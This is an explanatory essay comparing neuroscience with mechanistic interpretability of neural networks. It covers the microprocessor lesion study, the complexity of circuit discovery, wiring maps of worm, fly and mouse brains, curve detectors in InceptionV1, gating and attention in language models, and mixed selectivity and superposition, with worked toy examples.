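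A neuroscientist's blog post, *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, explains why learning might help. Engineers deliberately separate the levels of a computer so that people can design transistors without thinking about video games, and vice versa. Nothing on the chip therefore has to correspond to a gorilla or a barrel. In a brain or an artificial network, learning gradually adjusts the parts to improve the behaviour of the whole, which ties those parts more closely to things in the outside world. This would explain why researchers have found nerve cells that respond to the actress Jennifer Aniston.

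In the post, the writer presents this as a guess and asks whether anyone has made the argument rigorous. The car detector in InceptionV1 supports it, because its weights confirmed what its responses had suggested, whereas the chip's apparent brightness detectors would have failed the same check. But he does not think this is a full mechanistic explanation, and he thinks nobody has one for brains or language models.

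The choice of behaviours is another weakness of the chip study, because starting a video game involves many different operations at once. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, which discusses the experiment, uses a computer analogy to distinguish the processor from the processes that govern behaviour, and questions whether examining the processor is the best way to discover those processes. Jonas and Kording agree that their lesions would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They used whole games because neuroscientists cannot write a custom program for an animal.

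Suppose the researchers had made the chip only add one-digit binary numbers. The sum 1 + 0 gives 1 with nothing to carry, and 1 + 1 gives 0 with 1 to carry. If disabling a transistor leaves the digit correct in both sums but loses the carry in the second, the transistor probably helps to produce the carry. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that researchers who worked through the chip module by module, and then added the wiring diagram, might produce a description that would satisfy an engineer, but nobody knows what the brain's modules are.

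Interpretability researchers can choose inputs in this way. Lindsey's group replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The chip study is therefore good evidence against running a set of standard analyses on whatever a network is doing, but weaker evidence against an experiment designed to test one hypothesis. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with the approaches they were using. If they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one, but researchers who study language models have no comparable list of modules to look for.

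### Trading places

Some machine learning researchers have adopted neuroscience's aims as well as its methods. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, observes that the two fields are swapping goals. Neuroscientists increasingly judge a model by how well it predicts recordings from the brain, and the Brain-Score project ranks models on a leaderboard. Machine learning researchers used to care mainly about prediction, but some now look for causes inside their networks.

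The author uses the drug L-DOPA to show why prediction cannot replace explanation. L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels, but it can also cause headaches. A program might learn to predict from the headaches which patients will improve. But a painkiller that stopped the headaches would not undo the improvement, because the headaches do not cause it. On this view, a causal explanation consists of the predictive relations that still hold after such an intervention.

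Interpretability researchers can intervene in a network as much as they like, but the essay lists three ways they can still fail. The number of interventions needed to understand a circuit can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. An intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part. A simplified description that matches the model on familiar data can stop matching it on new data. The author thinks these results should worry both people who want to use neuroscience's tools on artificial networks and people who use them on brains.

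The essay reports no new experiments. It relies on published results about complexity and apparently on the chip study, so it should not count as independent evidence. However, many of the failures it describes occurred in artificial networks, where missing or noisy data cannot explain them.

### The cost of finding a circuit

The claim about exponential growth comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied this theory to questions about circuits. One of them is whether a network contains a small set of neurons that is enough, on its own, to produce the network's output on a given input. In symbols, they look for a circuit C such that

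C(x) = M(x) and |C| ≤ u

where M is the whole network, x is the input, |C| is the number of neurons in the circuit and u is the largest number allowed.

The simplest method is to test every possible set of neurons. Three neurons, P, Q and R, form eight sets: the empty set, P, Q, R, PQ, PR, QR and PQR. Each extra neuron doubles the number of sets, because every existing set can occur with or without it. A network of n neurons therefore has 2ⁿ sets.

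| Neurons | Sets to test | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 quadrillion years |

Looking only for small circuits does not help much. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and testing them all at the same speed would take about eight billion years.

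A problem with many candidate solutions is not necessarily hard. Twenty playing cards have more than two quintillion possible orders, but a person can sort them in a minute without trying each one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit is NP-hard. A fast method that worked on every network would therefore provide fast methods for a large family of other problems, none of which anyone has managed to solve quickly in general. A method is "fast" here if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method that works on every network exists. If they are right, the problem is intractable in the worst case, meaning that any method for finding small circuits will be slow or give wrong answers on at least some networks.

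The problem remains hard even when the network has few layers or the circuit has to be small. There is also no fast method that guarantees a circuit close in size to the smallest one. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder than finding one that matches it on a single input.

These proofs assume that the researcher can already see and change everything in a network, so they challenge the view that full access makes artificial networks easy to map. The same three researchers made this point earlier in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (2024), which disputes the idea that full access offers a shortcut to theories of the mind. Adolfi and van Rooij reached a similar conclusion about cognitive systems in general in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023). Even if researchers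 could remove the many practical obstacles, the computational difficulty would remain.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify easier questions. A researcher can quickly find every neuron that responds to all of one set of inputs and none of another by checking the neurons one by one. She can also quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output on one input, and at least one neuron that the circuit needs, for example by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. With 100 neurons this takes at most 100 tests, but the circuit may be much larger than necessary.

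Suppose a researcher is studying a network that outputs 1 if neuron P is active, or if neurons Q and R are both active, and that all three are active on her input. If she removes P first, the output stays at 1, but she then cannot remove Q or R without changing it. She reports a circuit of two neurons, although P would have been enough. If she had started with Q, she would have ended up with P alone. Adolfi and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why a well-known automated method that removes one component at a time can produce interesting circuits that are not the smallest, and why its results vary with its settings.

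The proofs may not apply to the networks people use. They cover every possible network, including one contrived to encode a difficult puzzle in its weights, and trained networks may be more orderly. The satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a long logical formula true. It too is intractable in the worst case, but programs solve many large examples that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers can translate some circuit problems into satisfiability problems and might use the same programs on them.

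Proponents of this view accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, but they think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful to the model or that contradict each other. This evidence is ambiguous, since a poor method can also fail on an easy problem. Finding the smallest circuits in many small trained networks, and measuring how quickly the required computation grows with network size, would be more informative. Judging by its title, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability: Automated Circuit Discovery with Provable Guarantees* (2026) is part of continuing research on methods with firmer guarantees.

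Researchers also may not need to find the smallest circuit. A physiologist can explain how the heart pumps blood without finding the smallest set of cells that would keep it beating. Lindsey's group wanted a description that correctly predicted the effects of their interventions, and did not claim it was the shortest.

### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that even if researchers could find every circuit, they might not be able to understand the result, because models are so large. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte (a billionth of a terabyte). If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, the commentary adds, engineers could probably have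 built a far smaller model. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar point in 2018, saying that if simple rules were enough to recognise pedestrians in images, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

A shorter explanation also tends to leave out the exceptions. A description that is right about 99.9 per cent of a million decisions is wrong about a thousand of them, and the commentary points out that risks often arise in unusual cases. It compares interpretability with meteorology, in which forecasters do not follow individual molecules, and recommends starting from large-scale patterns. It favours representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns. The commentary comes from people who use this method themselves. The method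 is closer to mechanistic interpretability than the commentary suggests, because Lindsey's group also steers models along patterns spread across many neurons. The main difference is that the group also asks how the model computes the pattern.

The commentary adds a list of past disappointments. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network, hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to another kind in a different dataset. Researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that were involved in one task, but those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. The list also includes disappointing practical results with sparse autoencoders.

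These cases justify scepticism about explanations that nobody has tested on new data, but not the commentary's conclusion that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". The list leaves out attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published about two months earlier and later gave similar results on Gemma 2.

Interpretability researchers can fairly reply to the argument about size that they do not need to fit a whole model into one paragraph. Olah's group proposed building an understanding from many small claims that others could check. For example, an engineer can explain on one page how the 6502 fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, and can then describe the adder or a single gate to anyone who wants more detail. That page does not contain enough detail to run Donkey Kong, so a short explanation of the chip does not mean that a much smaller chip could have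 run the game. Similarly, a researcher might explain in a paragraph how a language model looks up a state's capital without listing all the capitals it has memorised.

Olah argued at Cosyne, for a different purpose, that a model has to acquire some understanding to keep improving at predicting long texts. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, an account of his talk, compares this to building a machine that stays in the air as long as possible. Better springs and parachutes help for a while, but eventually the machine has to fly. If this is right, training favours general mechanisms over many special cases, and a general mechanism is more likely to have a short explanation. But a model can have both general mechanisms and special cases, as the memorised shortcut in the Dallas graph showed.

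The reply is less convincing for safety, where developers also worry about behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. A researcher can explain how a model names the capital of Texas because she knows which sentence to give it. She has no list of the unusual inputs that might lead it to do something dangerous, and many correct explanations of its ordinary behaviour would not give her one.

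## Does a complete wiring diagram explain a network?

Anyone who downloads an artificial network gets its complete wiring diagram, including the strength and sign of every connection. Neuroscientists have had a cruder diagram of one animal's nervous system since 1986, and of an adult fruit fly's brain since 2024. Their experience gives some idea of how much a wiring diagram explains without connection strengths, and artificial networks show what remains unexplained even with them.

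### Forty years with the map of a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long. The adult hermaphrodite has 302 nerve cells, which biologists can recognise from one worm to the next and have named individually. John White and colleagues published a map of their connections in 1986, with "The Mind of a Worm" at the top of its pages. The map took about a decade to make. Researchers traced the cells with felt-tip pens on printed electron microscope images, according to *Connectomes*, a review of the field by Kyllmann and Keesey (2026).

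The first map was incomplete. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Earlier researchers had filled this gap by assuming that a few reconstructed cells were typical of the rest. Biologists have still used the map to work out how particular sensations lead to particular movements, to build simulations and to choose which cells to study next.

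Neuroscientists could not work out the worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram. Gomez-Marin (2021), in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, accepts that the diagram helped them design and interpret experiments, but says they learned "virtually nothing" from it about why the worm behaves as it does.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested a more modest claim, that the map predicts how signals spread. They genetically altered worms so that a pulse of light could activate any nerve cell and each nerve cell glowed more brightly when active. Then they activated one cell at a time, every 30 seconds, and watched the other cells in the head. They covered 23,433 pairs of cells in 113 worms, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

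In 1,310 of these pairs (about 6 per cent), the second cell responded reliably to the first. This is a lower limit, because the researchers set a strict standard and left many pairs undecided. The responses partly fit the anatomy, since directly connected cells were more likely to affect each other than cells several steps apart. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs showed no effect, and some cells responded strongly to others they were barely connected to.

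A signal can also take an indirect route, so comparing each response with a single connection would not have tested the map fairly. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, estimating each connection's strength from the number of synapses and its sign from gene activity. The simulation predicted the strength of cells' responses less accurately than simply predicting the average for every pair would have. They then chose the strengths and signs that best fit their own measurements, without adding any connections, and the agreement improved but was still poor.

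### What the worm's map leaves out

The number of synapses between two cells is only a rough guide to the strength of their connection, and its sign (whether it excites or inhibits) can be harder to work out. Some cells release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals. In the worm, a cell called AFD has the molecular machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY, but it also releases a substance that excites AIY, and the net effect is excitatory.

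The second gap is that the map omits signals sent outside the wiring. Nerve cells release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and act on any cell with a matching receptor. Randi's group repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, and signals in the mutants fit the map somewhat better. The clearest case is a cell called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections. Activating it produced strong responses in three types of cell that should have stayed quiet according to the map, and in the mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. The researchers found 53 pairs of cells that may communicate only through neuropeptides. These signals travelled about as fast as the others, so they are not just a slow background influence.

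The third gap is the animal's changing state. When the researchers activated the same cell repeatedly, the response of a second cell often varied in size, timing and sign. Some of this probably came from differences between worms. Some may have come from recent experience, which changes synapses, and from chemicals that strengthen some connections and weaken others. Electron microscopy captures one dead animal at one moment, so it cannot show any of this.

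The comparison has weaknesses. The altered worms moved at only 0.02 millimetres a second when free, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the researchers held them still for the recordings. The simulation also relied on assumptions about the cells' electrical properties, some of which may be wrong. But RID's responses and the silent direct connections are clear mismatches between wiring and measurement, even without the simulation.

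The measured signals also predicted which cells would be active together in an undisturbed worm better than either the wiring map or the simulation did. This slightly favours measuring effective connectivity over mapping physical connections, but the result was partly expected because both sets of measurements came from the same kind of recording in worms that could not move. Modellers have begun to check their simulations against the measured signals. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates the cells that control forward and backward movement, activates them one at a time, and compares the results with the signal map from Randi's group.

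### Different settings, same rhythm

Measuring the strength of every synapse in one animal would not solve the problem. In lobsters and crabs, a small circuit of nerve cells drives part of the stomach with a regular three-part rhythm. Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder (2004) simulated many versions of this circuit, keeping the wiring the same but varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Versions with very different settings produced almost the same rhythm, so a researcher cannot work out the settings from the wiring diagram, even with a perfect recording of the rhythm.

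Suppose that a rhythm is normal when the strength of a synapse multiplied by the excitability of a cell equals 12. One animal has a strength of 2 and an excitability of 6, and another has 6 and 2. A neuroscientist who averages the two animals gets 4 and 4, whose product is 16. Neither animal has those values, and a circuit built with them would have an abnormal rhythm. Researchers who have to combine measurements from many animals, as Randi's group did, run this risk.

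The same example is also encouraging, because someone who knows that only the product matters can ignore the separate values. *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions* (2018) discusses models like this, which researchers call sloppy because their behaviour is sensitive to a few combinations of settings and hardly changes with the rest. If real circuits are sloppy, a useful explanation could be much shorter than a list of every connection strength.

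The separate values do matter for other purposes. Nerve cells with different numbers of ion channels, the pores that carry their electrical currents, can produce almost identical pulses. *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2026) points out that some drugs target these channels. Two cells that look the same in a recording could therefore respond differently to the same medicine.

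### The fruit fly

Since 2024, the strongest evidence for wiring diagrams has come from the fruit fly. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, its nervous system has 400 times as many nerve cells as the worm's and 7,000 times as many synapses. It was too large to trace entirely by hand, so software did much of the tracing, and the project still took about a decade.

Biologists have made predictions from the fly's wiring and then confirmed them. One concerns Dm3 cells, which lie in the part of the brain behind the eye. Under the microscope, their fibres had seemed to run in random directions. When researchers sorted the cells by what they connect to, they found three types, each with fibres along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. They predicted from the wiring alone that these cells help the fly see shapes, and recordings from living flies later supported this prediction.

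In another case, the wiring suggested a switch. Two groups of visual cells, A and C, both carry information about fly-sized objects. Kyllmann and Keesey describe one intermediate cell through which A inhibits C and another through which C inhibits A, so activity in either group silences the other. The switch lies close to cells involved in aggression, so researchers predicted that a fly's internal state would affect it. They used light to set off aggressive behaviour and confirmed that this behaviour depends on the switch.

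Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used the map's wiring to build a working model of the part of the brain that detects motion. They did not know the electrical properties of the cells, so they set them by training the model to detect motion in videos. The activity of the model's cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The model has only 735 adjustable values, according to the team's account on the blog Machine Learning for Science (2024). The number can be so small because the fly's visual system repeats the same arrangement across the eye, and cells of the same type can share their values, much as an image network repeats one detector across a picture.

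The researchers built this model using both the circuit's wiring and knowledge of what the circuit was for. In Marr's terms, microscopy gave them the implementation level, and decades of research on how flies see gave them the computational level. They used both to fill in the missing properties. A cell whose function nobody can guess would be much harder to model this way.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole fly brain without training the model on a task. They gave every nerve cell the same simple electrical behaviour, set the strength of each connection from its synapse count, and estimated its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from the chemical the sending cell was likely to release. By activating the simulated cells that taste sugar, they used the model to predict which cells make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of these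 predictions.

One reason this crude model worked when a similar one failed in the worm could be that the tests were different. Randi's group compared the size of the response in thousands of arbitrary pairs of cells, while Shiu's group asked which cells matter when a strong signal travels down a well-defined pathway. A map can be good enough for the second task but not for the first. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), which models the fly larva's brain, also suggests that the need for an exact map depends on the question. It attributes the brain's overall response to the number and strength of its cells' connections. In the model, the exact wiring matters for where inputs go and for patterns of activity in the mushroom body, a centre for learning and memory.

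A few recordings of neural activity can make up for much of what a wiring diagram leaves out. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a mathematical theory of predicting activity from wiring. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* describes two artificial networks with the same wiring, a "teacher" that stands for the brain and a "student" whose cells and synapses start with different properties. The researchers train the student to reproduce the teacher's activity. The shared wiring was often not enough to make the student behave like the teacher, even on a specific task.

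Recordings from a small number of the teacher's cells could settle the matter. Suppose the map shows that cell X excites cell Y, and Y excites Z, but nobody knows how easily Y fires. A recording of X alone can't show whether Y is silent or very active. A recording of Y shows how active Y is, and it also narrows down what Z can be doing, even without a recording of Z. The map makes each recording more informative because it shows which other cells the recorded one affects.

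### The argument over the mouse

Researchers in the MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, recorded nerve cells in a small piece of a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then mapped the connections in the same tissue. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* (2026) reports that both kinds of data exist for nearly 12,000 excitatory cells. It also reports that artificial networks whose starting weights and layout reflect the measured wiring do better on decision-making tasks than networks without these constraints. This result may be useful to engineers, but it doesn't explain what the mouse's cells do.

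Scientists disagree about whether to map the whole mouse brain. In 2020 Larry Abbott and colleagues argued for it in a commentary, "The Mind of a Mouse". They compared such a map with large projects in genomics and astronomy, which are valuable because scientists can keep returning to the same data with new questions. They illustrated the scale by representing brain volume as length. If the worm's brain were the width of an aeroplane seat, the mouse's would reach from Boston to Lisbon.

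Gomez-Marin reuses their image, writing that a traveller could photograph every inch of the way from Boston to Lisbon and still not know whether the trip was for a wedding or a funeral. His main objection is that a map describes one level, the synapses, while its promoters draw conclusions about other levels, such as behaviour and thought. He also objects that they propose to collect every detail because nobody knows which ones matter, when the job of theory is to decide what can be left out. He adds that the money and talent that go into one very large project are not available for others.

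The confirmed predictions in the fly, most of which appeared after he wrote, weaken his complaint that such projects produce little but promises, but they do less to answer his point about levels. The researchers who studied Dm3 cells already knew that the cells were part of the visual system, and those who found the switch already knew that its inputs carried signals about small moving objects. In each case the map suggested how a circuit might do a job that people already had some idea of. Size is also a problem, since the mouse brain has about 700 times as many nerve cells as the fly's, according to Kyllmann and Keesey. Although they are enthusiastic about connectomes, they call a connectome necessary but not sufficient.

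### A circuit read from its weights and rebuilt by hand

Researchers can read the exact strength of a connection from an artificial network's weights, rather than estimating it by counting synapses. The best evidence of what they can do with these weights concerns ten neurons in an early layer of the image network InceptionV1.

These neurons respond to curves, each at a different angle. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) checked this description in several ways in *Curve Detectors* before turning to the weights. They rotated photographs and found that as one neuron became inactive, the next became active. They drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average. One of them sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, to check that the patches that activated a neuron most strongly contained curves.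 Among patches that activated the neuron more weakly, he sometimes missed faint curves that it had detected.

The weights can then show how the network detects a curve. Each curve detector takes its input from simpler detectors in the layer before, at a grid of neighbouring positions in the image. Here is an invented grid of three by three weights:

```
-1   2  -1
 2  -1   2
-1  -1  -1
```

The positive weights form an arch. Suppose the threshold is 4, and an earlier detector has an activation of 1 wherever there is a piece of a line or curve. If it is active at the three positions along the arch, the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and the neuron's output is 2. If it is active along the middle row instead, as it might be for a straight line, the sum is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, and the output is zero. Anyone who knows what the earlier detector responds to can see from the grid that this neuron detects arches.

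The real grids are five by five, and each curve detector has many of them, one for each type of earlier detector. Olah and colleagues found that the grids rotate with the angle of the curve detector, so someone who understands one of the ten neurons practically understands the other nine. This reading is slightly approximate because some of the connections pass through a narrow intermediate layer, and the researchers multiplied the weights on either side of it together, ignoring a threshold in between. They also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

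The most demanding test was to rebuild the circuit. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a new network by hand, without training it, using only what they thought they had learned. Their network first detects edges, then combines them into lines and gentle curves, and combines those into the final curve detectors. It has around 50,000 weights, but most are rotated copies of one another, so the design can be described in a paragraph.

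The researchers compared the copy with the original on artificial curves of many sizes and angles, and the responses were approximately the same. In this comparison, they could predict from the wiring how the neurons would respond, which the worm's map had not made possible. The copy was less reliable than the original when colours and textures varied, as they do in photographs. Some of the small weights that nobody understood may be responsible, but the copy leaves them out, so it cannot be used to find out what they do.

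The agreement could also be worse in places than a broad comparison suggests. Cammarata and colleagues found that tiny changes in the angle or roundness of a drawn curve could greatly change a neuron's activation, and they saw the same weakness in neurons of even earlier layers. A simple explanation of what the neuron does on most curves would not predict these changes.

The researchers also expected to understand the curve detectors in a week, but they spent months on them. They say that the basic function of such neurons is usually clear at a glance, and that the months went into the details. A glance may be enough for a designer who wants to know roughly what a layer contains, but testing whether the weights explain the network requires the details.

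Later researchers described the same network differently, though its weights had not changed. The ten neurons leave gaps in the range of angles, and Cammarata's group had noticed that other neurons, which respond to two angles at once, partly fill them. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in these gaps, none of which corresponds to a single neuron. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argued that both the neurons and the autoencoder's features are fragments of a single, simpler feature that represents the angle of a curve as a position on a circle. On this account, some neurons repeat their response every 180 degrees because they respond to a second pattern that varies faster around the same circle.

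All three descriptions agree that this part of the network detects curves at every angle, and all three are compatible with the weights, which have been public the whole time. So even in the best case, researchers can use exact weights to check an explanation, but not to choose among several sound ones.

### When the same weight has different effects

Language models are harder to read in this way because the effect of a weight depends more heavily on the rest of the input. In the invented car detector, this dependence is simple. A weight has no effect while the sum is below the threshold, because the output stays at zero, and it counts in full once the sum is above it.

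Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two sums together. One carries a signal, and the other, the gate, decides how much of it gets through. Take an invented neuron that helps a model to predict words such as "loan". Its signal s is high on the word "bank" and reaches the neuron through a weight of 2. Its gate responds to c, which is positive when the earlier text is about money and negative when it is about rivers:

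output = max(0, c) × (2 × s)

The expression max(0, c) means c if c is positive and zero otherwise. The word "bank" gives s = 3 in each of these sentences:

| Text so far | c | Output | Change in output if s rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She owed money to the bank | 1 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 2 |
| She swam to the river bank | −1 | 0 × 6 = 0 | 0 |
| She walked to the bank | 0.5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 1 |

The weight from the signal to the neuron is 2 in all three sentences, but the effective connection is 2 in the first, 0 in the second and 1 in the third. The average is 1, which is right for the third sentence and wrong for the other two. As with the stomach circuit, an average can describe every case poorly. Real models mostly use gates that close gradually, but the same problem arises.

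Attention layers add another layer of dependence, because they also change where a signal comes from. For each position in a text, an attention head gives every earlier position a score, and then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. With two earlier positions P and Q and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are

e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12

where e is about 2.718. If position P holds a signal of 5, about 4.4 of it moves forward. Change a word so that the scores become 0 and 2, and only about 0.6 of the same signal moves forward. The weights that calculate the scores are fixed and known, but P and Q have a strong connection in one text and a weak one in the other.

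A researcher with the model can calculate all these effective connections exactly for any one text, but she cannot make a single list that holds for every text, because a new text may open different gates and shift the attention elsewhere. This is one reason each attribution graph from Lindsey's group covers a single prompt and takes the attention pattern as given. An explanation of the model would have to include rules for when each connection is active, and those rules are not written in the weights file. They follow from the weights as a good player's moves follow from the rules of chess and the aim of winning, and they may be as hard to work out.

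Neuroscience has a similar problem. Randi's group describes chemicals that strengthen or select some connections from a set of possible circuits, for example in the crab's stomach circuit. In a language model, the earlier text has a similar effect. The gate in the example turns a circuit about loans on or off, so calling that circuit either present or absent in the model as a whole would be misleading.

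### What full access removes and what it leaves

| Obstacle in a brain | With full access to an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Strengths and signs are unknown | Gone, because the weights give both |
| Chemicals carry signals outside the wiring | Gone, because every influence inside the network passes through a known calculation |
| Synapses change while the brain works | Mostly gone, because weights normally stay fixed in use |
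| Researchers can record only some cells | Gone, because they can record every activation |
| Connections change their effect with the brain's state | Still there, but a researcher can calculate the effect on any given input |
| Different settings produce the same behaviour | Still there in another form |
| The wiring does not show what a circuit is for | Still there |

The first four obstacles account for most of the difficulty in explaining the worm from its wiring diagram. A researcher who reads the weights of an artificial network won't miss a cell like RID, which affects others without a connection on the map. The researcher also doesn't need Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to choose a few neurons to record, since all of them can be recorded. The reconstruction of the curve detectors shows that this access can be useful. It helps most with a network that works alone. A chatbot that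 searches the web or keeps notes between conversations also depends on documents outside its weights, much as an animal's behaviour depends on its surroundings.

The problem of different settings takes a new form because the settings are now known. Double all three weights of the car detector, and its threshold as well. On the photograph of the car without the dog, the output is then

(1.2 × 2) + (1.0 × 1) + (−1.8 × 0) − 2 = 1.4

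instead of 0.7. If every weight that carries this output to later neurons is half as large as before, the network behaves exactly as it did, on every photograph. A complete list of weights therefore includes differences that make no difference, and a good explanation has to leave them out. Doubling and halving is an easy case, because a few lines of algebra reveal it. It is much harder to find out which of a language model's weights matter only in combination, or which of its small weights could change without any effect on what it writes.

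Exact weights do little about the last obstacle, which Gomez-Marin described with his trip to Lisbon. Jonas and Kording had the complete wiring of a microprocessor but could not use it to explain how the chip works. Lappalainen's group did better with much less information because they knew that their part of the fly's brain detects motion. Cammarata's group could recognize that a neuron detected curves because they already knew what curves are and could draw as many as they liked. A language model's stated task is to predict the next word, but this applies to every part of the model, so it doesn't explain what any particular part does. Researchers have to guess what a part is for before they can use the weights to check whether they are right.

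## Do artificial networks have natural parts, as tissue has cells?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a part of a network before they can work out what each part does. This is easier for biologists studying cells, because a membrane separates each cell from its neighbours. They can stain the nuclei, watch an embryo's cells divide or break up tissue with enzymes, and they will find the same cells. Sharkey and colleagues ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints", and many interpretability researchers hope that features are its natural parts. If they are, different tools should find the same features in the same network. But if features are only a convenient way of dividing up activations, different tools could give different lists without any of them being wrong.

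### From single cells to populations

Neuroscientists first looked for the brain's units of meaning in single nerve cells. In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued for the single-neuron doctrine, which holds that perception depends on a fairly small number of highly selective cells, each of which stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. In the doctrine's extreme version, which neuroscientists usually bring up as a joke, a "grandmother cell" fires only at the sight of one's grandmother.

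In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells that seemed to fit the doctrine. They recorded from epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to many different photographs of Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to photographs of other people. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, so it can't have been responding to a particular pattern of light and dark.

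These were probably not grandmother cells. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 people and things, and a cell responds to one of the 100 that the experimenters show her. If those 100 are a fair sample, the cell would respond to about 100 of the 10,000, but the experimenters would see it respond to only one. The electrodes also reached only a tiny fraction of the cells in the region, so if just one cell stood for Jennifer Aniston, the researchers would have been extraordinarily lucky to find it. The Aniston cell later also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

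Other cells do not seem to have a single meaning. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two pictures and their order, then use the memory in one of two tasks. Many cells responded to particular combinations of picture and task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and Rigotti's group argued that it helps the brain make complicated decisions.

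A small invented case shows how. An animal should press a lever for a green light in task 0 and for a red light in task 1. Let t be the number of the task, and let c be 1 for green and 0 for red. The animal should press when exactly one of t and c is 1. A cell that takes a weighted sum of t and c and compares it with a threshold cannot make this decision, whatever its weights. Now add a cell m with mixed selectivity, which gives 1 only for a green light in task 1. The sum

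t + c − 2m

is 1 in both cases where the animal should press and 0 in both cases where it should not. In the monkeys, the variety of such combinations was lower on trials where they made mistakes, which fits the idea that they relied on it.

He and colleagues point out that neuroscientists value mixed selectivity because it makes the brain's representations flexible, while interpretability researchers treat its counterpart, polysemanticity, as an obstacle. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), which proposes a different way of dividing up a network, also describes mixed selectivity as neuroscience's usual name for polysemanticity. But the match is loose, because Rigotti's cells combined things that belonged to one task, and the combination was useful. When an artificial neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the network has no use for the combination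 under the usual explanation.

If single cells mix several things, the information has to be read from many cells together. In the 1980s Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues found that cells in a monkey's motor cortex each fire most for one direction of arm movement and less for neighbouring directions. One cell's firing rate isn't enough to tell where the arm is going, but a weighted sum over many cells is. Neuroscientists call this a population code. A feature, defined as a direction in activation space, is the same idea applied to an artificial network. Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar change in interpretability. Researchers began with single neurons, partly in homage to the neuron doctrine, and then found that many were polysemantic. Attention heads turned out to be polysemantic too.

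### Three features in two dimensions

A population code spreads one feature over many neurons. The superposition hypothesis adds that a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, "dog", "bridge" and "music", whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

dog = (1, 0)  bridge = (−0.5, 0.87)  music = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the layer adds their directions. A later layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the activations, with that feature's direction as the weights. If only "dog" is present, the activations are (1, 0). The reading for "dog" is 1, and the reading for "bridge" is (1 × −0.5) + (0 × 0.87) = −0.5, even though there is no bridge. This false signal is called interference, and a later neuron that turns negative numbers into zero can remove it.

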